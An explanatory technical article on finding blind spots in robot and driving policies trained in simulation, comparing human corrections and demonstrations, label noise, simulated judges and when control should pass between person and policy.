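# Using human corrections and demonstrations to resolve conflicting training signals in a policy learned in simulation

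## Why a policy learned in simulation receives contradictory signals

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of training a machine, such as a robot or self-driving car, in a computer simulation and then using it in the real world. The machine usually makes some mistakes there that it never made in the simulator. A person can expose those mistakes by watching the machine or by doing the same job while it observes, and engineers can use that feedback to improve the machine or at least to learn where it needs supervision. But the person's signals often conflict with one another and with what the machine learned in training. In many of these cases, the person has judged two different situations correctly, but the machine cannot tell them apart.

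### Policies, rewards and what a simulator leaves out

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the system perceives. For a car on a highway, the rule might assign "stay in lane and hold speed" to one arrangement of nearby vehicles and "brake" to another. In reinforcement learning, a common way of learning a policy in a simulator, nobody writes this rule by hand. The program tries actions, the simulator computes what happens next, and a formula that engineers chose beforehand, the reward function, gives a number for each step: positive for progress, say, and strongly negative for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

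r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result is a simulated policy.

Robots can practise cheaply in a simulator, and their crashes do no damage. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once and drone controllers trained in simulation that beat human racing champions. Testing on real roads is slow. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

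Aljalbout and colleagues write that "there are no perfect simulators". Simulators treat bending parts as rigid, rarely model how a battery sags under load, and simplify the noise of real sensors. Simulated people follow simple patterns that real people do not. Many of these differences are tolerable. The same review notes that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences. A policy can handle a friction coefficient that is a little off, but not the omission of a whole class of object that calls for a different action, and nothing in the simulation reveals that omission. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it "false confidence" when a simulator is more benign than reality and so fails to expose real failures.

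### The ambulance that looks like any large white vehicle

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. A car learns to drive well in a simulator that contains ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. On a real highway, an ambulance approaches with its siren on, and the car registers it only as a large white vehicle, like many it has passed before. The policy learned in simulation is to keep driving near such vehicles, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over.

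The real situation, s, is the true state of the world at a given moment, including the ambulance. The perceived situation, o = O(s), is what the system registers of it. The function O can map several real situations to the same perceived situation, which is called perceptual aliasing. For example, if s₁ is the highway with the ambulance and s₂ is the same highway with an ordinary white vehicle in its place, then O(s₁) = O(s₂). The simulated policy π receives only o, so it must produce the same output for both.

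Whether that answer will do depends on s. Let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in real situation s and 1 if it is unacceptable. A perceived situation o is a blind spot, written B(o) = 1, when

there exists a real situation s with O(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

A blind spot is a perceived situation o for which the system's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation s that looks like o. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition, but states the condition that s looks like o, written O(s) = o, in the accompanying text rather than in the formula.

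Because the definition says "at least one", a perceived situation is a blind spot if one ambulance can produce it, even if the car passes ten thousand white vehicles without incident. A white delivery van and a white camper van may be indistinguishable to the car, but there is no blind spot if "keep driving" is acceptable beside both. The definition also depends on the policy, since a different π(o) could be acceptable where the old one was not. It depends too on who sets the standard in A, since a strict judge will find more blind spots than a lenient one.

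A system can fail to distinguish two situations because it lacks the relevant feature or because it never learned to use it. In the 2018 and 2020 papers, nothing in the system's representation of the world separates an ambulance from another white vehicle. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), the system's sensors detect the difference, but it was not trained to use that difference. A policy trained in a simulation without ambulances will ignore the features that distinguish them, just as it ignores the colour of the trees. The car drives on in both cases, but the prospects for fixing the policy differ considerably.

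The car's measured uncertainty will generally not be high in this situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that measures of a model's own uncertainty mislead when its representation is flawed, because the errors occur where its confidence is high. Detectors for unusual inputs have the same weakness, since they need a feature that distinguishes the unusual case. The missing information has to come from outside the system, and the obvious source is a person who can see the ambulance.

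### Two kinds of conflict

The person can supply it through corrections or demonstrations. In a correction, the person watches the system act and takes over or signals an error when its action is wrong. In the car, the person sits in the driver's seat and grabs the wheel. In a demonstration, the person drives while the system compares each of the person's actions with the one it would have taken. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines demonstrations as records of the states an expert visited and the actions the expert took there. Such records are usually used for copying the expert, but here they are used to find action mismatches, the moments when the policy would have acted differently from the person.

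Suppose a person supervises the car on ten trips, and a large white vehicle comes alongside on each one. On nine trips it is an ordinary vehicle, so the person leaves the wheel alone and the system labels "keep driving" acceptable. On the tenth it is an ambulance, so the person takes the wheel and the system labels the same action unacceptable. The person judged every situation correctly, but the system perceives all ten as the same situation and therefore records contradictory labels for it. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an account from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, uses a similar example to explain the work. Contradictory human labels for one perceived situation are the first kind of conflict. A majority vote would classify the situation as safe, so the researchers used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a statistical technique for noisy labels.

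In the second kind of conflict, a human demonstration contradicts the simulated data. The simulated data contain many moments with a large vehicle alongside, and staying in lane was the best action in all of them. In the demonstration, a large vehicle is again alongside, but the person pulls over. A single demonstration is enough to produce this conflict, even when no human labels contradict each other. The 2019 paper works with conflicts of this kind. One of its test tasks is a three-lane highway where the simulator has cars and trucks but no ambulances. The full list of features includes 27 that describe the nearest ambulance in each lane, and a policy trained without ambulances did not need any of them.

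Contradictory labels of the first kind can both be true, but with the second kind, either the person or the simulated policy may be wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) assume that people have blind spots too. Their imagined driver knows how to respond to an ambulance but is uncomfortable on highways with large trucks, where the policy has had extensive practice. If the two disagree next to a truck, the policy is probably the better guide. Both actions may also be acceptable, since there is often more than one reasonable way to pass another vehicle.

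### Where the approach comes from, and how far its tests go

The 2018 paper, by Ramya Ramakrishnan and Julie Shah of MIT and Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, was the first to state the problem in this form. Besmira Nushi, also of Microsoft Research, joined them for the 2019 paper, which extended the problem to the human's blind spots. The 2020 journal article extended the original method and dropped the assumptions that the person acts optimally and that the policy is optimal for the simulator.

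All of these studies were done in simulation. The 2018 and 2020 experiments used two simple video games, and the 2019 paper added the highway task. In Catcher, a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit, and the policy receives three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's two coordinates. The team trained the policy on good fruit only, then moved it to a second version of the game that stood in for the real world. In that version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the policy loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath it. The three numbers don't include the type of fruit, so the policy cannot distinguish bad fruit from good. Bad fruit therefore plays the same role as the ambulance in the driving example. In the other game, a variant of Flappy Bird, the bird has to fly low when it approaches copper pipes and high when it approaches steel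 ones, but the policy's input does not include the pipe's material.

In their 2018 and 2020 work, Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated the human with a second policy trained on the "real" version of each game. This policy counted an action as acceptable if the action's estimated value was close enough to that of the best one available. A simulated human like this has no reaction delay or lapses in concentration. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work and expect slow human reflexes to cause trouble, because a late correction can be matched to the wrong action. Temming's *A new AI training program helps robots own their ignorance*, a news report on the 2019 paper, also noted that real-world testing was still to come. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the reasoning works when its premises hold, but they provide very little evidence of how common such blind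 spots are in machines that people actually use.

*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) says that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a "pattern of driverless AVs" interfering with first responders. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a robotaxi that tried to overtake two police cars as they slowed highway traffic ahead of a construction vehicle. In Austin, another robotaxi blocked an ambulance. Its operator, Waymo, told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the road (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). None of these reports establishes a cause, so they don't show that the ambulance example has occurred in practice, since a car can recognise an ambulance and still choose a bad manoeuvre.

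### Why more data alone does not settle it

The natural reaction to contradictory data is to collect more. Where two real situations look identical and need different actions, that cannot work, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the share of ambulances among the large white vehicles the car meets, and suppose that the right action is to pull over for an ambulance and to keep driving otherwise. The policy cannot tell which it is facing, so the most it can do is pull over with some fixed probability q. Its error rate is then

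p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The policy's lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the fraction of vehicles that are ambulances. If one in ten is an ambulance, the policy with the fewest errors never pulls over for an ambulance and is wrong one time in ten. Another hundred thousand labels would make the estimate of p more precise but would not lower the minimum. Engineers could decide that missing an ambulance is far worse than a needless stop and have the car pull over every time. It would then be wrong nine times in ten, and needless stops on a highway are also dangerous.

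*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) proves the general version for a "student" policy that imitates a better-informed "teacher". If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student's imitation error stays above zero whenever such states occur with nonzero probability. The paper's solution is to restrict the teacher, from the start of its training, to information the student shares. This is sensible when the teacher is a program, but a human driver who ignored whatever the car cannot perceive would drive past the ambulance, even though the resulting labels would be consistent.

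More training in simulation does not solve this problem. If the simulator has no ambulances, extra hours in it only add more of the kind of data the policy already has. Adding ambulances does not help if the car's representation still reduces them to large white vehicles, because the simulated data then contains the same contradiction. Domain randomization, a popular technique that varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy copes with a wider range of conditions, also assumes that the system's representation is good enough to act on, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe.

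Information that separates the two cases does help. A microphone that picks up sirens would provide it. Sometimes the system's recent observations are enough. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives a robot's policy a history of observations as well as the current one, partly because distinct states can produce the same observation. Similarly, two seconds of video might reveal flashing lights that a single camera frame misses. If the sensors already register the difference but the policy learned to ignore it, as in the 2019 paper, new simulated scenes or new labels may well be enough, provided that training makes use of the neglected feature.

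One way to respond to a conflict is to leave the policy alone, mark the perceived situation as a likely blind spot, and have the system ask a person for help whenever it comes up. The car cannot distinguish an ambulance from another large white vehicle, but it can distinguish a large white vehicle from a small red one, so it can ask for help only near large white vehicles. The other way is to change the policy. Ramakrishnan and colleagues preferred marking in 2018, arguing that an update meant for the ambulance would also alter the car's behaviour beside every vehicle that looks like one. In 2019 they again chose to hand over control, even though the sensors in that work did carry useful features, because learning the right policy can take much more data than learning where the present one fails. Marking requires someone to remain available to answer. It can also serve as a first step, with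 a person covering the marked situations while engineers work on a sensor or a policy that can recognise an ambulance.

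## Choosing between corrections and demonstrations

Collecting human feedback on a simulated policy first requires deciding whether the policy will be in control until a person corrects it or a person will be in control throughout. This choice determines which situations appear in the data, and later processing can only partly make up for missing situations.

### Who is in control

With corrections, the car follows its own policy, so the person sees the mistakes it really makes, and each label is a judgment of the car's own action. But the person has to watch all the time, including long stretches when nothing goes wrong. The car may crash if the person reacts too late, and the mistake never shows if they react too early.

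Demonstrations are easier for the person than corrections, because the person only has to drive while the system records each time the policy would have acted differently. But a careful driver avoids the trouble that the policy would have driven into, so the recording may contain none of those situations. A difference in actions is also weaker evidence of a policy error than a correction is, since both actions can be acceptable.

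Watching a robot for mistakes is hard. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports a user study in which people supervised a robot while also classifying objects. They had difficulty dividing their attention and noticed trouble mostly when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already explored. Supervisors may therefore miss mistakes that lack these cues, such as a car driving smoothly past an ambulance.

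### What each signal reaches in two games

The two games that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used in 2020 make the difference easy to see. In the simulator version of Catcher, the reward at each step is

W − |p − f|

where W is the width of the screen and p and f are the horizontal positions of the paddle and the fruit. The policy therefore learns to move underneath every fruit. In the "real" version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, which the policy cannot see, and for that fruit the reward becomes |p − f|, which grows as the paddle moves away. The 100-point penalty applies when the paddle is directly underneath.

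In Flappy Bird, the policy receives five numbers: the heights of the upper pipe, the lower pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipe. It gains 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for a crash and gains 0.1 whenever it flies above a set height, so it learns to stay high and swoop down at the last moment. In the "real" version, this is still the right approach for steel pipes. Copper pipes, which look the same to the policy, cause a heavy wind near the ground, so at these pipes the policy loses 100 points for flying high and gains 0.1 for flying low.

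When a bad fruit starts to fall, a simulated human giving a demonstration moves the paddle away at once and keeps it away. The policy would have moved towards the fruit, so the recording contains action mismatches, but only far from the danger. In a correction, the policy steers the paddle towards the fruit until the simulated human rejects an action and substitutes the best one, so the data include situations nearer the fruit before they end. In Flappy Bird, a demonstration shows the bird flying low at a copper pipe, while in a correction the bird flies somewhat higher before the simulated human steps in.

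Neither corrections nor demonstrations cover the space directly beneath a bad fruit, so a system that learned from corrections has no labels to use if a round begins close to it. To measure the effect of this gap, the researchers let the policy continue through the danger and collected labels along the way. The system then predicted blind spots much better, but on a road this method would mean letting the car crash. As a safe substitute, they used the corrections to estimate how one situation leads to the next, then copied each unacceptable label forward to the situations the policy would probably have reached. This worked about as well as the dangerous method in Catcher and also helped in Flappy Bird, though it can mark some safe situations as dangerous.

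How close the system gets to danger before a correction depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge rejects anything short of the best action, so the paddle turns away almost immediately and the corrections cover much the same situations as demonstrations. A lenient judge steps in only when an action is dangerous, which gives the system labels from situations it would otherwise miss. A supervisor who wants informative corrections should therefore step in as late as safety allows.

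### Five ways of collecting the labels

Corrections and demonstrations differ in the situations they cover and in what their labels mean, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference matters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing five ways of collecting data.

| Scheme | What determines the situations | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
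| Corrections | The simulated policy, until the person steps in | Whether the policy's action is acceptable |
| Demonstrations | The person's driving | Whether the two actions match |
| Demonstrations reviewed afterwards | The person's driving | Whether the actions match and, for each mismatch, whether the policy's action was acceptable anyway |
| Random situations with verdicts | A random draw | Whether the policy's action is acceptable |
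| Random situations with mismatches | A random draw | Whether the two actions match |

Reviewed demonstrations carry the same kind of label as corrections, so any difference between them comes from the situations visited. Reviewed and unreviewed demonstrations cover the same situations, so comparing them isolates the effect of ambiguous mismatches. The random schemes remove the bias from following anyone's driving, but they serve only as a baseline for comparison because nobody can place a real car in randomly chosen traffic. None of the schemes removes perceptual aliasing.

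In Catcher, the random schemes gave the best predictions of blind spots, which shows how much the choice of situations matters. Reviewing the demonstrations unexpectedly worsened the results when the reviewer was lenient. The reviewer confirmed that moving towards a distant bad fruit was still acceptable, so the system stopped treating those situations as suspect. The policy then continued towards the fruit, into a region with no labels. Without the review, there were false alarms between the paddle and the danger, so the system asked for help there and the answers steered it away. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that demonstrations sometimes miss important errors and sometimes are enough to keep the system out of dangerous regions.

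### What people do when they supervise

The supervisor in these games was a program. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how real people behave. Eight participants, all familiar with steering robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The pilot produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the team also trained a reference policy and used its estimates of future reward to score the robot's and the person's actions.

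Many simulated humans step in when the robot's current action is bad. The participants did not follow that pattern. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action was about as good at the moments when people took over as at other moments. The difference lay in the progress over the previous k steps,

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

where V(s) is the reference policy's estimate of the reward still to come from situation s. Before a takeover, V itself tended to level off or fall, so this measure of progress was close to zero or negative. On data held back for testing, a rule based on stalled progress caught 60.6% of the moments of intervention, against 44.9% for a rule based on bad actions. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, so stalling explains only part of the behaviour. Participants also understood their job as stepping in when the robot was failing or making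 too little progress, which may have encouraged the pattern.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) provides independent support from a different task. In the study, 27 people watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and stepped in once per run. Novices relied on clear signs such as stalling and stepped in earlier. More experienced people gave the robot longer to recover, although only five participants counted as experienced. Two supervisors can therefore produce quite different data from the same policy, as a strict and a lenient judge do in Catcher.

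A stall takes several steps to become visible. If the system labels the action under way at the takeover as unacceptable, it may label the wrong one, even when the person reacts quickly. Some mistakes involve no stall at all. In Catcher, the paddle glides straight under the bad fruit, and the *Q-OIL* pilot provides little evidence of how quickly people would react to an error like that.

The participants' corrections were often poor examples to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored an action a in situation s by

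n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

where n is the estimated number of steps to the goal after the action and a* is the best action. The best possible score is 1. Interventions averaged 3.16 and ordinary human demonstrations 1.91. The ratio exaggerates small slips when the goal is only a few steps away, but a separate measure points the same way: in 30.1% of intervention segments, the arm ended up further from success than it began. A takeover is better evidence that something is wrong than it is of what to do instead.

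A correction is not even a reliable sign of error. Across individual participants, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People may also favour a different solution from the one the policy eventually settles on, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy ends up grasping it from the right, even though both can work. With real people, some takeovers will reject acceptable actions, although the 2020 study treats corrections as free of the ambiguity that affects mismatches. Because corrections are unreliable, *Q-OIL*'s training method uses them to guide exploration rather than as ideal examples.

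### When control should go back to the policy

Once the person takes over, a correction becomes a short demonstration. The person's actions determine which situations come next, and the longer the person stays in control, the more of the data covers things the policy could already do.

The moment of takeover matters for the same reason. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one policy on equal amounts of expert data from a simulated drawer task. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately, which amounts to a full demonstration, and 78% of the time when the expert took over at step 80. But in the main comparison, corrections that began only after an outright failure gave worse results than full demonstrations in 12 of 15 settings. The experts in these simulations were programs, so the results don't account for human reaction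 times, but they show that corrections are not always a better use of an expert's effort than demonstrations.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the switch from policy to person and back for a two-armed robot. Its monitor stores the camera images and actions from the runs used to train the policy. It finds the stored moments that look most like the present one, then computes how well the images match and how far the policy's proposed actions are from the stored ones. While the person is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions in the background so the monitor can check whether the policy is ready to resume.

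Tang and Zhi set separate thresholds for taking control away from the policy and giving it back, using successful demonstrations held out of training. While the policy is in control, the monitor rejects a proposal if either score falls in roughly the worst 5% of scores from those demonstrations. While the person is in control, it accepts a proposal only if both scores fall outside the worst 30%. Two rejections in a row transfer control to the person, and two acceptances in a row return it to the policy. Because the requirement for returning control is stricter, control doesn't switch back and forth. The monitor also searches its whole memory during a takeover, since the person may have finished part of the task.

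The team tested this on seven physical tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a lidded box. Policies trained on 30 demonstrations per task succeeded 30.9% of the time on average. Adding ten full demonstrations per task, which took about 466 seconds to record, raised this to 56.0%. Two rounds of corrections in which the operator decided when to switch gave 68.6% and took 179.9 seconds of operator control. Two rounds with automatic switching gave 80.0% and took 122.9 seconds.

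Tang and Zhi suggest that operators hand back control too late and so dilute the data with situations the policy already handles. This is plausible, but the automatic system also chose when to take over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handback timing. The averages also obscure differences between tasks, as extra demonstrations beat manually switched corrections on three of the seven. The times include only the time operators spent steering and leave out the time they spent watching, which is a large part of the operator time that corrections require.

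The team tested the switching separately by moving the box 5 cm in ten runs and leaving it alone in ten others. The monitor transferred control correctly in both directions every time the box moved and never interrupted an undisturbed run. Two earlier monitors interrupted eight or nine of the ten undisturbed runs.

The monitor would probably fail with an ambulance. The images would match stored moments beside ordinary white vehicles, and "keep driving" would match the stored action. Both scores would look good, so the monitor could return control to the policy while the ambulance was still alongside. When the system lacks the relevant feature, the person has to decide when to hand back control.

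It helps if the person correcting the policy can see what it is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that displays the robot's planned path. Operators took over before an expected error and returned control once the displayed motion looked acceptable. Policies trained on these early corrections made roughly a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on corrections without the preview. With plain imitation, though, success rose on two tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on another.

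The handover from the human back to the policy can also put misleading data in the record. In *I3L* (2026), a training method for mobile robots, the robot holds still after a correction until the policy has produced a new plan. The hold commands do not count as the policy's predictions and should not be labeled as such.

### Combining demonstrations with a short monitored session

A sensible default is to start with demonstrations and then add a short session of corrections. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this by fixing the number of demonstration labels at 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, then adding increasing numbers of corrections. In both games, the combination earned more reward than demonstrations alone. *RaC* (2025), a method for teaching robots long tasks, follows the same order. Experts demonstrate, the team trains a first policy, and people then intervene in later rounds.

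The demonstrations come first because they take little effort to collect and the supervisor can use their mismatches with the policy's actions to decide where to look. The collector should keep a mismatch even if a reviewer finds the policy's action acceptable, at least until the monitored session has covered the situations that follow it. During that session the policy drives, and the supervisor takes over as late as is safe, then returns control once the hazard has passed and the policy's next action is acceptable.

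The session can be short if the mistakes are common. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses interventions to guide an otherwise unchanged robot policy. Average success on four tasks rose from 69% to 78.5% with the first ten intervention episodes per task and reached 90.5% with 50, but the last ten added only 1.5 points. Someone collecting interventions can work in small batches and stop when a new batch raises success only slightly.

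That stopping rule fails for rare hazards. If one large white vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, a session with 50 such vehicles has only about a 5% chance of including one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so an uneventful session provides almost no evidence about how the policy handles ambulances. The collector should stage an encounter with an ambulance on a closed track, where the supervisor can also safely wait longer before taking the wheel.

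## Recording human feedback as acceptable and unacceptable actions

Corrections and demonstrations are both stored in a log, where each entry marks one of the system's actions as acceptable or unacceptable. The system learns from the person only through this log. Two identical marks can rest on very different evidence, so the engineers have to record where each one came from.

### What one record contains

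A record describes one moment and needs six fields. Here are two examples, both from drives past a large white vehicle.

| Field | A correction | A demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived situation | Large white vehicle alongside | Large white vehicle alongside |
| System's action | Keep driving | Keep driving |
| Person's action | Pull over | Change lanes |
| Label | 1 (unacceptable) | 1 (unacceptable) |
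| Source | Correction | Demonstration, not reviewed |
| Time | Drive 10, 42.6 s | Drive 8, 18.2 s |

In the correction, the car was actually driving on when the person took the wheel because the vehicle was an ambulance. In the demonstration, the person was driving and the system only computed what it would have done. If a supervisor does not take the wheel, the field for the person's action stays empty.

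The label in a correction comes from the function A(s, a), which returns 0 for an acceptable action and 1 for an unacceptable one. The system records

l = A(s, π(o))

where π(o) is the action it chose. In a demonstration nobody evaluates A. The system compares the two actions and records

l = 0 if the person's action equals π(o), and l = 1 otherwise.

The person judges the real situation s, including the ambulance, but the system can only record the label under the perceived situation o. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore keep one list of labels for each perceived situation, (o, [l₁, …, lₖ]). This is easy in Catcher, where the policy perceives only three numbers. A car's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so engineers would first have to group similar images, a step the 2020 study leaves to future work.

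The log should store both the action the system proposed and the action the car carried out. If it stored only the action carried out, the tenth drive would look like a success, because the car did pull over for the ambulance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends marking which stretches the policy controlled, which the person controlled, and which the policy controlled after regaining control. It also recommends recording what triggered the takeover and how the episode ended. An episode that succeeds after a takeover counts as assisted, even if the policy finished it alone.

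Storing the proposed action also keeps old records usable. If engineers later retrain the car to change lanes beside large white vehicles, the label from the tenth drive is still a valid judgement of "keep driving", but it no longer shows what the car does.

### Ten drives, three logs

Each of the ten drives past a large white vehicle provides one record, made as the vehicle draws level with the car. On the tenth drive, the vehicle is an ambulance. The system's action is "keep driving" every time. On drives 8 and 9, the vehicle is an ordinary van that wanders slightly in its lane, but the car does not detect this. A human driver would move over to give the van more room, but would not object if the car stayed where it was.

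| Drives | Real situation | What the person would do | Corrections | Demonstrations | Reviewed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Ordinary vehicle | Keep driving | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 | Van wandering slightly | Change lanes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | Ambulance | Pull over | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unacceptable labels | | | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The demonstrations contain an action mismatch on drives 8, 9 and 10. In the review, the person finds that "keep driving" would have been acceptable on drives 8 and 9, so the labels for those two drives change to 0.

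The corrections and the reviewed demonstrations agree here only because the log has one record per drive. A full log would have many records per drive, and the two kinds of feedback would soon differ because the two methods take the car into different situations.

### Two sources of noise

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term *state representation noise* for contradictions that arise because several real situations look alike to the system. For example, the nine acceptable labels among the corrections together make a blind spot look safe. A single unacceptable label from a reliable judge proves that the blind spot exists, but acceptable labels can't rule one out, however many there are.

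*Action mismatch noise* arises when the person and the system choose different actions and both are fine, as on drives 8 and 9. It makes safe situations look dangerous. Suppose the same person also drives past ten small red cars and changes lanes beside three of them out of habit. That log would have seven acceptable labels and three unacceptable ones, the same as the ambulance demonstrations, even though driving on was fine every time.

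Reviewing a demonstration removes the mismatch noise but leaves the state representation noise, because the reviewer's labels are still recorded under a perceived situation that covers both vans and ambulances. The source field matters because an unacceptable label is weak evidence if it comes from an unreviewed demonstration, but close to proof if it comes from a reviewed demonstration or a correction, apart from the false alarms that real supervisors raise.

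### Strict and lenient judges

Whether "keep driving" was acceptable beside the wandering van depends on who is judging. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated this difference with a cut-off on lost value. The policy that served as their simulated human supplied an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in real situation s and acting well afterwards. The value lost by choosing a is

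Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

where a* is the best action available. They calculated this loss for every action in every situation, sorted the losses from smallest to largest and picked a cut-off δ at a chosen percentile. A(s, a) is then 0 if the loss is below δ and 1 if it is not.

With some invented values for the ten drives, the calculation looks like this.

| Drives | Value of "keep driving" | Best action and its value | Value lost | Strict judge | Cut-off of 10 | Cut-off of 60 |
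|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 10 | Keep driving, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 9.5 | Change lanes, 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −40 | Pull over, 10 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 if δ ≤ 50, so 0 |

A strict judge accepts only the best action, so it rejects "keep driving" on three drives. A lenient judge with a cut-off of 10 rejects it only when the car is beside the ambulance. With a cut-off of 60, the judge accepts every action, so the log no longer shows the blind spot even though the ambulance is still stuck behind the car.

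Strictness also changes the amount of mismatch noise. The strict judge counts all three mismatches in the demonstrations as real errors, so the log contains no mismatch noise. The judge with a cut-off of 10 counts two of the three as harmless, so those two are noise. A more lenient judge therefore produces fewer blind spots, but a mismatch becomes a less reliable sign of one.

In the 2020 experiments, the lenient judge's cut-off was at the 95th percentile in Catcher and the 70th in Flappy Bird. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they produced judgements that seemed sensible for each game, such as rejecting a paddle that gets too close to a bad fruit. The same percentile can allow worse mistakes in one task than in another. A cut-off at the 95th percentile may exclude only the disastrous mistakes in a task where most possible mistakes are trivial, but it will accept most of the disastrous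 ones in a task where they make up a fifth of the total.

A judge of this kind evaluates one action at a time, whereas people also respond to how the last few seconds have gone. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated human that takes over with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another when it doesn't. They ranked six learning methods by final success, and the ranking was the same whether this program or real people supervised. Rankings from a simulated human that reacted to single bad actions agreed less well with those from people. The test covered only six methods, and the team had tuned the first program on data from real supervisors, but the result is a reason for caution about methods that have been tried only with a single-action judge.

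### What silence means

The simulated judge in the 2020 study assessed every step, so the absence of a correction meant approval. A person who does not correct the car may approve of its driving, but may also be looking elsewhere, waiting to see whether it recovers, or trusting it because it has done well so far. *Physical AI* similarly notes that fewer takeovers do not indicate improvement if failures increase.

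One solution is to avoid treating the absence of a correction as feedback. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed letting the policy drive until the person decides to take over, after which the person keeps control until they choose to hand it back. The method logs only the person's driving, as pairs of a perceived situation and the person's action. An older method, DAgger, switched control between the person and the policy at random from one step to the next. Kelly and colleagues argued that people steer badly when the car responds to only some of their commands, which makes their recorded actions worse.

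The researchers tested HG-DAgger with a human driver on a real car, using computer-generated parked cars as obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy that simply copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to establish a difference, but a larger set of tests in simulation showed the same pattern.

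HG-DAgger also records the policy's "doubt" at each takeover. The policy consists of several neural networks, and doubt measures how much their outputs disagree. The average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers serves as a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. Like other measures of a policy's own uncertainty, doubt would probably stay low beside the ambulance.

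HG-DAgger would record only the tenth drive, not the nine uneventful ones, so the only response to large white vehicles in its log would be to pull over. Only the ordinary demonstrations used at the start of training could stop the policy from pulling over beside every white van.

### Counting undisturbed actions as good enough

By contrast, *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) counts the car's actions as good enough when the person doesn't intervene, except for the last few before a takeover, which count as bad. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the person leaves the car alone while it is doing well enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The person's own actions after the takeover become examples to copy. Engineers can also mark the start of the recovery as bad, since the car is still somewhere it should not be.

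From these marks, a program learns a cost C(o, a) for each action in each perceived situation, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. B is the borderline between good enough and bad. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

- max(0, C(o, a) − B) for each good-enough action,
- max(0, B − C(o, a)) for each bad action,
- max(0, C(o, a) − C(o, a′)) for each action a by the person and every alternative a′.

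HG-DAgger uses only the last of these, and a small example by Spencer and colleagues shows how that can fail. A car can turn left or right, and if it turns left, it reaches a place where the person always has to take over and steer it out. A policy that turns left and then copies the person's steering perfectly has no error on HG-DAgger's data, yet the person still has to take over every time. Marking the approach to that place as bad adds a training signal that favors turning right.

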